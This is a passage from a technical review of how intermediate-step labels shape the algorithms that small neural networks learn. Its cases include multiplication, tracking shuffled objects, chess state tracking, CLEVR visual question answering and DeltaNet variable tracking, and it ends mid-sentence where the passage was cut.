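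There is less evidence about how the auxiliary-loss network works. Bai and colleagues ran the sensitivity test and the probes only on the implicit chain-of-thought and standard networks. In the auxiliary-loss network, they examined attention patterns and found a similar system for storing and retrieving pairs, as well as a second-layer head that reads all the necessary digits at once. They describe the mechanism as similar but not necessarily identical. Probing this network for ĉ_k would have added little, because the auxiliary loss trains it to predict ĉ_k. Activation patching would have been more informative, but they did not use it on any of the three networks.

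### The dose

Each of the 80,800 training examples was labelled with eight running sums, for a total of 646,400 labels. The experiment shows that eight numbers per example are enough, in place of a 46-token solution. Bai and colleagues did not vary the share of labelled examples, so their experiment does not show whether labelling only a small share would be enough. Gokul and Meher varied the share of labelled steps on a paper-folding task, but saw no clear effect at any share they tried.

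A program can compute these labels from the two input numbers, so the difficult part was knowing which number to use as the label. Bai and colleagues could choose ĉ_k because long multiplication is fully understood and because they had already analysed a network that succeeded. Someone training a model on a task with no known algorithm has neither advantage.

### Learning to multiply without step labels

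The running sum was sufficient in this experiment, but other work shows that step labels are not always necessary. More data and larger models also help. Deng and colleagues trained a pretrained GPT-2 Small on answers alone, with ten times as many examples, and it got 29% of four-digit products right. They also cite the 2-billion-parameter version of MathGLM, a family of models trained for arithmetic, which answers 95% of such problems correctly without writing steps.

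The choice of examples can also make a large difference. In *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2024) started with a one-layer transformer that got no five-digit products right. Adding layers raised accuracy to only 1.6%. It reached 99.9% when they also reversed the answer digits and used a larger share of easy problems, in which all but one digit of the second number is zero. The answer to such a problem is a single row of long multiplication, so the easy problems teach an intermediate result even though all the targets are ordinary answers.

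Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, found that a change in formatting had an even more surprising effect. They trained six-layer transformers on a million four-digit products, chosen to include plenty of carries. They trained only one network on ordinary digit strings, and it got 1% right. Three networks trained with a space between digits, each with a different random seed, got 89%, 80% and 78%. As in Bai and colleagues' experiment, the unspaced network never learned the middle digits. Satariyan and colleagues offer a plausible explanation, though they have not yet tested it against others. A transformer predicts each token from the position just before it. Without spaces, that position must represent one digit while predicting the next. With spaces, the model predicts each digit after the first from the position of a space, which has no digit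 to represent.

They did use activation patching, on pairs of problems with the same or nearly the same sum of products in a column but different carries into it. They copied the activations at the space before the answer digit from one problem to the other. In their best network, patching column 3 after the fifth of six layers changed the digit to the one the copied carry implies in 84% of cases. The network therefore uses what it stores at that position. Because the paired problems have the same or nearly the same column sum, the test can't show whether this is the carry alone or the whole running sum ĉ_k. Either way, a network can learn to use carry information without supervision of the steps.

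*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (Wei, 2026) argues that multiplication does not inherently require combining distant digits. Wei places the product of each pair of binary digits in a cell of a grid. Long multiplication then becomes a series of updates in which each cell depends only on its neighbours. A network with 321 parameters learned the update rule from numbers of two to six bits and then correctly multiplied every tested pair of 4,096-bit numbers.

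This experiment used complete process-level supervision, since every training example was a grid and its correct next state. But it worked only with a suitable architecture. Transformers trained on the same grids also predicted every next state correctly in training, but failed on longer numbers, where they had to apply the rule many times in a row. Wei's explanation is that their attention depends on grid size, so a pattern learned on small grids fails on large ones.

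### Proofs that written steps can become internal

Theoretical work on implicit chain of thought has concentrated on parity, where the intermediate steps are simpler than in multiplication. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies the parity of a secret set of *k* bits in a string of *n*. The intermediate steps form a tree. With *k* = 16, the first level contains the parities of eight pairs of bits, the next level combines these into four parities, the next into two, and the last into the answer.

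Training starts with all the steps visible. Each later stage blanks out the lowest visible level, so 16 bits need log₂ 16 = 4 stages. The proof shows that the first stage trains the first layer to compute the pairs, the second stage trains the second layer to combine them, and so on. Layers that have already learned their level barely change because their gradients are extremely small.

Each stage takes a single gradient step on a fresh batch of on the order of *n*^(2+ε) examples, where ε is any fixed positive number, so the total is on the order of *n*^(2+ε) · log₂ *k* examples. Doubling the length of the string requires a little over four times as many examples per stage. When the model is trained on answers alone, gradient descent can need exponentially many steps. Huang and colleagues also trained a four-layer network with *n* = 30 and *k* = 16. It reached 100% accuracy, and each layer's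 attention settled on the correct pairs.

The proof relies heavily on the architecture. Fixed gates assign each layer to one level of the tree, a special mask limits which positions it can read, and training rounds the attention weights to whole numbers after every step. The tree structure is therefore built in, though the network still has to learn which bits belong to the secret set. The proof also uses a lot of intermediate supervision. With 16 bits, every example has 14 intermediate labels in the first stage, 6 in the second and 2 in the third. Only the last stage uses answers alone.

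*Learning through Internalization* gives a corresponding count for its one-layer network. For a string of *d* bits, each phase needs on the order of *d*³ examples, times a logarithmic factor, and there are *k* phases because training removes one step at a time. This network's single layer reads all the relevant bits at once, whereas Huang and colleagues' network works through the tree layer by layer. Gradually removing the steps can therefore produce quite different internal procedures in different architectures.

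In the same paper, the researchers trained transformers to keep a running total that wraps around at a fixed number, first with every intermediate total written out and then with fewer and fewer. At equal parameter counts, wide networks learned to answer without written steps more often than deep ones, which suggests that the networks did not reproduce the steps one layer at a time. Many runs stayed accurate on ordinary test sequences, but accuracy on sequences with unusually distributed totals fell as the written steps were removed. Bai and colleagues tested their networks on ordinary four-digit products, so their accuracies of 100% and 99% would not reveal such a weakness.

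## Tracking shuffled objects: a preliminary task that decides between two algorithms

In Bai and colleagues' multiplication experiments, networks trained only on answers failed. Li and colleagues studied a task that networks do learn, using either of two algorithms, and found that training on a different task first can determine which algorithm they learn. In this task, a few objects start in a known order, a series of shuffles rearranges them, and the network gives their order after each shuffle.

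Many other problems, such as simulating a finite automaton, can be rewritten as shuffles of five objects. Such problems are still difficult for current systems. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) reports that no pretrained model in its tests, including closed frontier models, robustly solved the third of its four difficulty tiers, which includes shuffles of three objects.

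### Two ways to follow four shuffles

Suppose three objects start in the order ABC.

| Shuffle | Order afterwards | Swaps in this shuffle | Swaps so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap positions 1 and 2 | BAC | 1 | 1 (odd) |
| Move the last object to the front | CBA | 2 | 3 (odd) |
| Swap positions 2 and 3 | CAB | 1 | 4 (even) |
| Swap positions 1 and 2 | ACB | 1 | 5 (odd) |

A person would probably work down the table one row at a time. A transformer that did the same would need about one layer per shuffle, so a 12-layer network could not process 100 shuffles.

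The *associative algorithm* combines neighbouring shuffles first. The first two shuffles together swap positions 1 and 3, and the last two together move the last object to the front. The next layer combines these results. Swapping positions 1 and 3 turns ABC into CBA, and moving the last object to the front then gives ACB. The grouping doesn't affect the result, because a₀a₁a₂a₃ = (a₀a₁)(a₂a₃). After layer *l*, each position holds the combined effect of the most recent 2^*l* shuffles, so seven layers are enough for 100 shuffles.

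The *parity-associative algorithm* first works out whether the total number of swaps is odd or even. Each order of the objects can be reached by an odd number of swaps or by an even number, but never both. Five swaps is odd, so the final order must be ACB, BAC or CBA. This step takes only a few layers for a sequence of any length, because the network only has to count the odd shuffles. The algorithm then combines neighbouring shuffles in a tree, as before, to determine which of the remaining orders is correct. One version would track which object is last. Here that is B, and the only remaining order with B last is ACB.

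To combine the two halves in the second stage, the network needs to know the parity of the first half as well as which object is last. In the example, the first two shuffles leave A last, and the next two move the middle object to the end. The middle object is B if the order after the first two shuffles is CBA, but C if it is BCA. Li and colleagues describe this step only vaguely because different networks represent the additional information differently. They suspect that the networks use a brittle method, perhaps partly memorisation.

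### The training runs

Li and colleagues generated a million sequences of 100 shuffles, for three objects and for five, and used 90% of them for training. They mostly analyzed Pythia-160M, a small language model pretrained on ordinary text. They also trained GPT-2 and Pythia models of several sizes, starting from pretrained or random weights, with up to 12 orders of the training data.

The training loss covers the order after each of the 100 shuffles in a sequence, so 900,000 training sequences supply 90 million labels. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) calls this dense supervision and reports that transformers needed it to follow variables through records of running code. If only the final order matters, the other 99 labels in each sequence are already process-level supervision. But they don't determine which algorithm the network learns, because both algorithms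 give the correct order at every step.

Model family and pretraining had a large influence on which algorithm a model learned, but model size made little difference. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two algorithms, whether pretrained or not. Pythia models usually learned the associative algorithm if pretrained and the parity-associative one if trained from scratch.

### Telling the two algorithms apart

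For activation patching, Li and colleagues used pairs of sequences that differed only in the first shuffle, and overwrote the activations at every position up to a chosen point. In a tree, information about the first shuffle moves to later positions with each layer, so the number of positions that must be overwritten to change the answer grows exponentially with depth.

Both types of network showed this pattern when the two sequences led to orders of the same parity, but they behaved differently when the orders had opposite parities. In parity-associative networks, the last position had already received the parity by around layers 3 to 5. Overwriting earlier positions after that point could still change the predicted order, but the new prediction had the wrong parity. Li and colleagues found little variation in these patterns across 200 pairs of three-object sequences.

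Other tests separated the same two groups:

| Test | Associative | Parity-associative |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe for parity | Fails until the last layer, and sometimes there too | Succeeds from an early layer |
| Attention heads that favour odd shuffles (three objects) | Highest score 3.3% | Highest scores 90.1% and 86.4% |
| Longer sequences | Accuracy on parity and on the full order drops at the same length | Accuracy on the full order drops first |
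| Course of training | Parity and order improve together | Parity comes first, then order |

The attention score is the share of sequence lengths from 5 to 80 at which a head attends significantly more to odd shuffles than to even ones. A network would need such a head to count the odd shuffles.

Networks with the associative pattern in the probes always had it in the patching results too. They tended to learn faster, reach a lower loss and stay accurate on longer sequences.

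### Training on something else first

In the main intervention, Li and colleagues first trained models to report only whether the sequence was odd or even, then trained them on the full three-object task. GPT-2 and Pythia models that started from random weights learned the parity-associative algorithm. Randomly initialized Pythia models usually learn this algorithm anyway, so the more informative test used pretrained Pythia models, which usually learn the associative algorithm. When trained on parity first, they consistently learned the parity-associative algorithm instead.

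Li and colleagues do not report how long this preliminary stage lasted or how many sequences it used, so we can't tell from the experiment whether a hundred parity labels would have been enough or the models needed millions.

A second method added an auxiliary loss that trained the network to make parity readable by a linear classifier at an early layer, such as the third. These models also consistently learned the parity-associative algorithm. In a variant, the classifier had to recover both the parity and the current shuffle, to keep the network from discarding the shuffle. Models trained this way learned the same algorithm but typically generalised better, though Li and colleagues give no figures for the improvement. The difference suggests that two auxiliary targets can favour the same type of algorithm and still produce models that generalise differently.

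To push models towards the associative algorithm, Li and colleagues first trained them from scratch on artificial documents made up of the six possible shuffles of three objects. They generated the documents with a topic model, a simple statistical method for producing text. Each document mixed four topics, which differed in how often each shuffle appeared. In one topic, for example, 85% of the tokens were "swap positions 1 and 3". The models learned to predict the next shuffle in the document and then trained on the tracking task, where all of them learned the associative algorithm.

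These documents contain no object orders or parity labels, so it is unclear why they had this effect. The explanation is unlikely to be a shortage of odd or even shuffles, which would make parity less useful. Li and colleagues got the same result with a second set of topics, and their published probabilities imply that odd shuffles make up about 89% of tokens on average in the first set and 41% in the second. Predicting the documents requires the network to distinguish shuffles of the same parity, which may discourage it from grouping them together, but the experiments don't test this.

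As a control, Li and colleagues trained models on random sequences of shuffles, which have no pattern to learn. The proportion of models that learned each algorithm stayed the same, so extra training on the same symbols is not enough to change which algorithm a model learns.

They also tried starting with short sequences, on which they expected parity to be less useful, and lengthening them from 10 shuffles to 25, 50 and then 100. This had no obvious effect. Two of five GPT-2 models learned the associative algorithm and three learned the parity-associative one. All five were perfect on 25 shuffles, but only the associative ones remained accurate on 50 before they were trained on that length.

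### Other ways to influence the choice without step labels

The topic-model result means that when a model changes algorithm after process-level supervision, the information in the step labels need not be the cause. Gatmiry and colleagues' sorting networks changed algorithm after a small adjustment to their starting weights, and the variety of the training data can also change which algorithm a network learns. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025) analyses a one-layer transformer that has to find a trigger token and copy the token associated with it. The network learns to match the trigger itself if the distances between triggers vary enough in training. Otherwise, it learns to copy from particular positions and fails when the trigger appears somewhere new.

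Information about steps can also come through the input instead of the training targets. In *Distinct Computations Emerge From Compositional Curricula in In-Context Learning*, Lee, Lampinen and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on a calculation made of two simpler ones. Some models saw examples of the simpler calculations in the prompt, while others saw only the full calculation. The first group learned different strategies, was more robust at the same prompt length, and could solve new combinations without an example of the combined task.

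An experiment on step labels therefore needs a control with the same amount of preliminary training but uninformative labels. Li and colleagues' random sequences partly serve as this control, but random parity labels on the same sequences would be a closer match.

### A correct label that favours the weaker algorithm

Every parity label in the preliminary task was correct, and one of the two algorithms uses parity as an intermediate quantity. The labels still led models to learn the algorithm that generalises worse. Checking the labels for mistakes would not have revealed this problem.

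Parity doesn't depend on the order of the shuffles, so a network can make quick progress on it without learning to combine them. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, prove a general result about what a model can always work out from a list of shuffles if it ignores their order. When the list can contain any shuffle of *n* objects, parity is all the model can always work out.

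It may then make little further progress. Zhang and Li trained small transformers from scratch on sequences of 100 shuffles, again with a label after every step. Beyond a short initial stretch of each sequence, the networks tracking three objects got the parity right but chose randomly among the three orders with that parity. Even after five million training updates, a network tracking four objects gave reliable orders for only the first nine shuffles. From the 17th shuffle onwards, it got the parity right 99.67% of the time. When it did, it picked the right order 8.28% of the time, about the rate expected from choosing randomly among the 12 orders with that parity.

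Limited depth may be part of the reason, because Zhang and Li's main networks had four layers, and a tree that combines pairs can cover only 16 shuffles in four layers. They also found that the training signals for telling the remaining orders apart largely cancel across examples, but their interventions did not establish that this is what holds the networks back. Belinda Li, lead author of the original experiments, gives a similar account of the parity-associative models in MIT's *The unique, mathematical shortcuts language models use to predict dynamic scenarios* (2025). She says that models that rely on a heuristic early in training build it into their mechanism and tend to generalise worse.

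The running sum in Bai and colleagues' multiplication experiment was a better label because it contains all the information from earlier columns needed to compute the next one. Running parity is enough to compute the parity of a bit string, but not to track shuffled objects, because an odd order could be ACB, BAC or CBA, and the next shuffle turns each into a different order.

This suggests labelling a quantity that contains everything the next step needs. Two experiments are weak evidence for this rule. The full order after each shuffle also satisfies it, yet networks given those labels still learned either algorithm. A more direct test, which Li and colleagues did not try, would be to label the combined effect of neighbouring shuffles, which the associative algorithm computes in its first layer.

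The parity labels also added no information that the main task lacked, because the order of the objects determines its parity. A correct order label already excludes every network that a parity label would exclude. Counting the hypotheses that the labels rule out, as in Altabaa and colleagues' theory, therefore can't explain the effect. The preliminary stage changed what the network learned first, and that seems to have influenced what it learned later.

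### How strong is the evidence?

Li and colleagues have good evidence for two distinct types of network, because several methods separate the same groups. Their evidence that the preliminary tasks changed the algorithm is weaker. In those experiments, they classified models by their accuracy at different sequence lengths after 10,000 training steps, without waiting for the full patching and probing patterns. Those 10,000 steps are about 7% of a full run, which has about 140,000 steps (20 passes through 900,000 sequences in batches of 128).

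Their reason was that a model's early errors predict its eventual algorithm. A model counts as parity-associative if its parity predictions remain accurate on longer sequences than its predictions of the full order. This is a reasonable shortcut for models that start directly on the tracking task. But a model that has just trained on parity starts the main task already better at parity, so it could look parity-associative at step 10,000 even if it would later have learned the associative algorithm. The auxiliary loss creates a similar problem.

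The topic-model result doesn't have this weakness, since those models had no earlier training on parity. Patching the parity-trained models at the end of training would be a much better test. If they had learned the parity-associative algorithm, overwriting early positions in the middle layers should still produce orders with the wrong parity.

The steering experiments also used only three objects. A network of fixed depth can in principle track three objects through any number of shuffles, but this is thought to be impossible with five. Li and colleagues observed both algorithms with five objects, but did not report whether the preliminary tasks influence which one a model learns in that case.

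### Shuffles and stories in plain English

Whether the task is written in symbols or English may matter too. Li and colleagues wrote the three-object shuffles as English instructions and trained two Pythia models, one pretrained and one from scratch, to give the final order. The pretrained model showed the parity-associative pattern, while the from-scratch model looked more like the associative type, the reverse of what Pythia models usually did with symbols. This reversal could be chance, since there was only one model of each kind, but it is a reason not to assume that a preliminary task would have the same effect in another format.

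Larger models may use neither algorithm when they follow ordinary text. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave pretrained models with up to 70 billion parameters descriptions of objects in boxes, followed by instructions to add, remove or move some of them. In a 13-billion-parameter model, linear probes at the end of the question could read the contents of the box being asked about with nearly 90% accuracy, but the locations of all the objects mentioned with less than 30% accuracy. Earlier layers did not represent earlier contents of the box. The models appeared to gather the relevant information in parallel once the question identified the box.

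Tang and colleagues suggest that their results differ from Li and colleagues' because their own instructions name the objects, so a model can retrieve the names without working out each intermediate state. They also did not train their models on the task. The models' method was fragile, since they handled "remove" by suppressing the object's name everywhere, even though the instruction applied to only one box.

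## Labelling only some steps or some examples

Li and colleagues gave their networks the order of the objects after every shuffle and never tried giving less. Liu and colleagues had tried fewer labels three years earlier, on sequences of 100 steps. They included each correct state in the training targets with probability *p*. At *p* = 0.1, a network gets about ten labels per sequence, at positions that change from one sequence to the next. They compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network that processes one symbol at a time and updates a fixed-size memory, and averaged the results over 25 runs.

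As labels became rarer, the transformers kept their accuracy on parity, but their accuracy on shuffles of five objects fell significantly. The LSTMs stayed accurate on both.

Hiding labels makes good solutions harder to find but doesn't exclude any, because a network that gets every state right fits any subset of the labels. A likely reason for the difference between architectures is that an LSTM has a single update rule to learn, and a label at any step tests that rule. A transformer has to spread the work over its layers, and five objects require many of them. With every state labelled, the best eight-layer transformer got only 51.8% of the five-object states right, while the best 16-layer one got 99.9%.

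Models may also still learn parity from sparse labels because the labels fall at random positions. A label on the third position gives the model an easy three-bit parity problem, and at *p* = 0.1 about 41% of sequences have a label somewhere in the first five positions. Labelling only the complete string provides no such short problems. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) trained four-layer transformers with only the final answer as the target, and the models failed to learn parity even at modest lengths. On strings of length 8, with 65,536 training examples, they got only 50% to 59% of the training examples right, hardly better than guessing. The two experiments differ in too many other ways for a firm conclusion.

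Even a small share of the labels was a large number, because Liu and colleagues drew between 600,000 and 5 million fresh sequences over the course of training, depending on the task. One label per sequence would come to at least 600,000 labels.

Their results also show how noisy such a curve can be. With every state labelled, the best of 20 eight-layer transformers got 99.7% of parity states right, but the median got only 84.9%. With one or two runs at each value of *p*, chance differences between runs could easily be mistaken for an effect of the labels.

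In another of Liu and colleagues' experiments, every step had a label, but the label gave only part of the state. For five shuffled objects, it gave the first entry of the current order, which carries about a third as much information as the whole order (log₂ 5 = 2.3 bits against log₂ 120 = 6.9). The best of 25 transformers still predicted these labels with 99.6% accuracy. This doesn't establish that partial labels at every step work better than occasional full labels, because these sequences had 40 steps instead of 100, and the 99.6% is the best run, not an average.

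### The same labels in a different place

The strongest effect in Liu and colleagues' paper didn't depend on the number of labels. They trained transformers on 40-bit strings with all 40 running parities as targets, so *p* was 1. Like Shaw and colleagues' counters, these networks were much less accurate on longer strings and on strings with an unusual share of ones.

Liu and colleagues then also wrote the same 40 parities into the input, alternating with the bits. During testing, the network read its own earlier predictions instead. Combined with a bias towards recent positions, this gave perfect accuracy on strings of up to 128 bits, and on strings in which 5% to 95% of the bits were ones. The network had almost certainly stopped counting, although the only evidence is its behaviour. Without the recency bias, the written parities didn't improve accuracy on longer strings.

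Both kinds of network had the same labels on the same examples, so they received the same amount of supervision. They differed in whether they could use a label as an intermediate step towards the answer or only as a target to predict, and in how strongly their architecture encouraged the first use.

### Naming the piece in a chess move

In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) varied the amount of supervision in a less artificial setting. They trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch to predict the next move in records of real games. The records give each move as two squares, such as f1 and b5, without naming the piece. To predict where the piece on f1 might go, the model has to infer from the earlier moves that the piece is a bishop.

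The extra supervision was a letter for the type of piece, placed before a random share of the moves during training only. Each letter could be worked out from the moves themselves, since the earlier moves determine where every piece stands.

| Training games | Best share of moves with a letter | Approximate number of letters | Test perplexity without letters | Test perplexity with letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
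| 15,000 | 25% | 275,000 | 23.6 | 15.9 |
| 50,000 | 25% | 925,000 | 11.6 | 10.4 |
| 200,000 | 15% | 2,250,000 | 7.7 | 7.4 |

Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely moves between which the model is undecided, so lower is better. The letters reduced it by 33% with the fewest games, but by only 4% with the most. The best share fell as the number of games grew, while the number of letters it amounted to rose about eightfold. (Toshniwal and colleagues tried only six shares, so 15% and 25% are neighbouring settings.)

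More letters eventually made the model worse. On the smallest training set, labelling half the moves still helped, but with a letter on every move, perplexity was so high that the paper's graph omits it. This happens because a model that always sees a letter before a move learns to rely on it, and the letters are absent in testing. When 25% of moves are labelled, about 6% of training games reach the eleventh move without a letter. At 50%, only about 0.1% do, so the model gets little practice with letter-free games like those in the test.

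A second version of the experiment supports this explanation. When Toshniwal and colleagues put letters on every move in testing as well as in training, perplexity was 16.2, 10.0 and 7.2 for the three training sets, about as good as the best result from partial labelling or slightly better. So the full set of labels was not harmful in itself. Training the model to predict the piece through an auxiliary loss, without ever showing it the letter, should avoid the mismatch, though they didn't test this.

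### What the letters taught the chess model

Researchers can also use the letters to test the model directly. After 51 to 100 moves of a game, Toshniwal and colleagues gave the model the letter for a type of piece, such as a knight, and checked whether it then predicted the square of a piece of that type that could legally move. When the letter matched the type of piece that the player moved next, the model was right 91.3% of the time after training on 15,000 games, 98.2% after 50,000 and 100% after 200,000. A model trained without letters can't take this test, so the results don't show how much of this ability came from training with them.

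A second test does allow a comparison. The model saw the starting square of the next move and had to name a legal destination. Here are its illegal answers in 1,000 positions, leaving out a handful of moves that no piece could make:

| Training games | Letters | Wrong kind of move for the piece | Path blocked by another piece | King left in check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | No | 168 | 48 | 40 |
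| 15,000 | Yes | 20 | 58 | 38 |
| 50,000 | No | 16 | 30 | 25 |
| 50,000 | Yes | 3 | 30 | 18 |
| 200,000 | No | 1 | 10 | 12 |
| 200,000 | Yes | 0 | 19 | 11 |

The letters nearly eliminated one kind of mistake, moving a bishop as if it were a rook, but did little to reduce the others. Detecting a blocked path requires the positions of several other pieces, and the letters give no information about those pieces. The small increases in blocked-path errors don't necessarily mean that the letters did harm, because a model that no longer moves bishops like rooks has more opportunities to make blocked-path errors.

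This is a smaller change than switching algorithms. The labelled model got better at the quantity in the labels, but there is no sign that it reorganised the rest of its board tracking around that quantity. Training on more games could also provide the same benefit. With 50,000 games and no letter labels, the model chose a legal destination 92.9% of the time, against 88.4% with 15,000 games and letter labels.

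LSTMs responded differently to the same letters. Their rate of legal destinations hardly changed with 15,000 games (from 60.2% to 59.5%), rose with 50,000 (from 73.8% to 77.5%) and fell slightly with 200,000 (from 93.4% to 92.8%). In Liu and colleagues' experiment, recurrent networks did better than transformers when labels were scarce, but in chess, with few games, only the transformer benefited from the labels. An architecture that does well without step labels may therefore not be the one that benefits most from them.

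### Programs for questions about pictures

The smallest amounts of process supervision in this early work come from visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about an image. Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues (2017), in *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning*, used CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated pictures of simple solids, with about 700,000 training questions. Each question comes with a program that answers it. For "How many red cubes are there?", the program starts with all the objects in the scene, keeps the red ones, then keeps the cubes among those and counts them.

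Their model has two parts. A program generator reads the question and writes a program. An execution engine then builds a network by connecting small neural modules, one for each instruction, and applies it to the picture. They first trained the generator on a limited number of questions labelled with programs, then trained the modules on all the questions, using the programs the generator wrote. Finally, they trained both parts together, using only whether the final answer was right as the signal.

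*Neural-Symbolic VQA* (Yi, Wu and colleagues, 2018) kept the generator but replaced the learned modules with ordinary Python functions. A separate vision network turned each picture into a list of objects with their shape, size, colour, material and position.

| Model | Programs in training | Share of questions | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi and colleagues | 90 | 0.013% | 74.4% |
| Yi and colleagues | 180 | 0.026% | 89.5% |
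| Yi and colleagues | 270 | 0.039% | 99.8% |
| Johnson and colleagues | 9,000 | 1.3% | 88.6% |
| Johnson and colleagues | 18,000 | 2.6% | 95.4% |
| Johnson and colleagues | 700,000 | 100% | 96.9% |

Much of the supervision saved by going from 9,000 programs to 270 was supplied in other forms. Yi and colleagues wrote the meaning of every instruction by hand, so their model never had to learn what "count" does. They also trained the vision network on 4,000 pictures with the attributes of every object labelled. Those labels are also process-level supervision, but the number of programs doesn't include them.

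Yi and colleagues also selected the 270 programs by template rather than at random, taking one, two or three questions from each of CLEVR's 90 templates. If all the templates were equally common, random sampling would need about 460 questions on average to include every template at least once. Johnson and colleagues tested what happens when the labels miss some of the structures. With programs for short questions only, their model got 95.9% of short questions right but 55.3% of long ones, while a model trained without programs got 64.3% of long ones right. The first model's programs mentioned the right objects but stopped too soon. More training on both kinds of question, without any new programs, raised its accuracy on long questions to 77.8%.

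Programs were not necessary for good answers. A model called MAC answered 98.9% of the questions correctly without seeing any programs. Programs mainly gave the model trained on them a procedure that people can read, and they also reduced the number of answered questions it needed.

### Why a modular model's procedure is readable

In an ordinary network, a question can influence the answer by any route through the weights, so researchers need probes and patching to find out what the network does. In these two models, the part that produces the answer receives only the picture and the program, not the question. If the program omits the word "red", nothing later in the model can use that word, so the program accurately records which operations the model applied and in what order.

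How much more the record shows about each step depends on the modules. In Yi and colleagues' model, each instruction is a Python function that works on a list of objects, so anyone can print the list after every step. In Johnson and colleagues' model, a module labelled "left" is a small neural network, and its label doesn't guarantee that it finds things on the left. To check what the modules do, Johnson and colleagues changed one instruction at a time, such as "left" to "right" or "purple" to "blue", and saw large changes in the answer and in the parts of the picture that influenced it. This test resembles activation patching. They illustrated it with selected examples and didn't report a success rate.

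Yi and colleagues report that Johnson and colleagues' model got 88.6% of the answers right but recovered only about half the true programs after training on 9,000 of them. Reading its programs revealed that it often wrote a long, wrong one that happened to produce the correct answer. The true gap may be smaller because, as Johnson and colleagues note, an exact comparison counts a program as wrong when it does the same thing as the true one but is written differently. Yi and colleagues' model recovered 88% of programs from 500 examples.

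A model with readable steps can still compute one of them from the wrong feature. In one version of CLEVR, every cube in the training pictures is grey, blue, brown or yellow, and every cylinder is red, green, purple or cyan. The test pictures swap the two sets of colours. The accuracy of Yi and colleagues' model fell from 99.8% to 63.9%, because its vision network had learned to recognise shapes by their colour. Recognising shapes this way fits all the training data, as do the unintended concepts that Marconato and colleagues count, but here the network learned it even though the shape labels were correct. More labels from the same pictures would not have helped, because colour predicts shape in all of them. Showing the shape recogniser only greyscale pictures raised accuracy on the swapped colours to 98.4% with no new labels.

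### A lookup that small transformers could not learn

All of this work dates from 2017 to 2022, and most of the networks were small and trained from scratch. Two papers from 2026 revisit how dense the labels need to be.

*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* tests seven theories of what transformers can do against the results of training. One task is a simple lookup, in which the network receives the edges of a graph and has to say whether a particular edge is among them. Four of the theories predict that this is easy for transformers, two predict that it is hard, and the seventh doesn't apply. Small transformers failed when only the final answer was labelled, but the task became learnable when every edge had a label. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson conclude that the obstacle was in the learning, not in what the architecture can represent.

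Some of the benefit attributed to the labels may come from the order of the input. These transformers read from left to right, so a network can mark an edge as the one in the query only if the query comes before the edges. That order also makes the task easier. Each position only has to compare its own edge with the query, and the final position only has to detect whether any of them matched, whereas a network that reads the query last has to store every edge in a form it can search later. The same transformers easily learned a similar task, detecting whether a symbol occurs anywhere in a string. Training a network with the query first but a label only on the final answer would separate the effect of the order from the effect of the labels.

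Large pretrained models solved this lookup without task-specific training or writing out their reasoning. The amount of step-level supervision a task needs therefore depends on what the model has already learned, and a result from small networks can overstate the amount needed.

### Occasional glimpses of a program's state

The other paper, *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, turns the shuffling task into transcripts of Python sessions. Each command swaps or rearranges some variables, and occasional print statements show the value of one or more of them. The model learns to predict the text, so each printed value serves first as a label and then as a clue for later predictions.

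The researchers deliberately never printed the complete state. If they had, the model could have ignored everything before the last printout. As in chess, more information in the input would have let the model avoid learning what they wanted it to learn.

Researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a pretrained transformer, on records of 64 commands that included printouts of variable values. They varied how often the printouts appeared, from one per command to one every four commands. When each command swapped two variables, accuracy fell rapidly as the printouts became rarer. When a command could rearrange all the variables at once, the model didn't learn the task.

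They then trained three models from scratch, each with 280 million parameters, on 15,000 records. Each record had up to 64 commands, with up to eight between printouts. One model was a transformer and the other two were versions of DeltaNet, a recurrent network that updates its memory by multiplying it by a matrix at every step. Only one version of DeltaNet learned to track the variables, and it did so in all five runs. It also handled records with 128 commands and a printout every 16 commands.

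The two versions of DeltaNet differ in a single restriction. The matrix has the form

*A* = *I* − β*kk*ᵀ,

where *I* is the identity matrix and the network chooses the unit vector *k* and the number β for each input. Take two variables and *k* = (1, −1)/√2. With β = 2, the matrix is

*A* = [0 1; 1 0],

which swaps the two values exactly. With β = 1, every entry is ½, so both variables end up with the average of the two values, and the network can no longer tell which was which. The successful version allows β up to 2, and the other stops at 1. No number of printouts would have made an exact swap available in a single such step to the restricted version.

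The researchers also looked inside the successful network and found that, in one layer, a single attention-like unit, or head, consistently set β to about 2. When they scaled down β in each of that layer's heads in turn, accuracy fell only when they changed that head. This is better evidence of how the model works than any of the earlier dose experiments on ordinary networks provide. But they examined only one model, trained on a mixture of spacings, so the result doesn't show whether rarer printouts lead to a different mechanism or just to slower learning.

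Some of what real programs do isn't visible in the input. If a line of code swaps *a* and *b* with probability one half, no model can determine their order afterwards without a printout. That printout adds new information, whereas shuffle labels, parity labels and piece letters repeat something the input already implies. When swaps are random, the number of printouts therefore limits how accurately any model can track the order, however well it has learned.

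### What the required dose depends on

The effect of partial labelling depends on the task, even when everything else stays the same. Liu and colleagues' transformers could do without most of the labels for parity but not for five shuffled objects, and the chess letters corrected one kind of error but barely changed two others. Architecture can matter more than the amount of labelling. Recurrent networks learned from sparse states where transformers didn't, in 2022 and again in 2026, and a limit on one number in DeltaNet determined whether it tracked perfectly or not at all.

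Plain data can often replace labels, and for the picture questions we can estimate the rate of exchange. Yi and colleagues reached 99.8% accuracy with 270 programs and the answers to all the training questions. They reached the same accuracy with only 9,000 questions, each with a program. About 8,700 extra programs therefore replaced roughly 690,000 answered questions, or about 80 per program. In Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty's theory, an annotated example also replaces a number of plain ones, and the number depends on the task.

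The curves are also far from straight. Yi and colleagues repeated their experiment with scenes from the game Minecraft:

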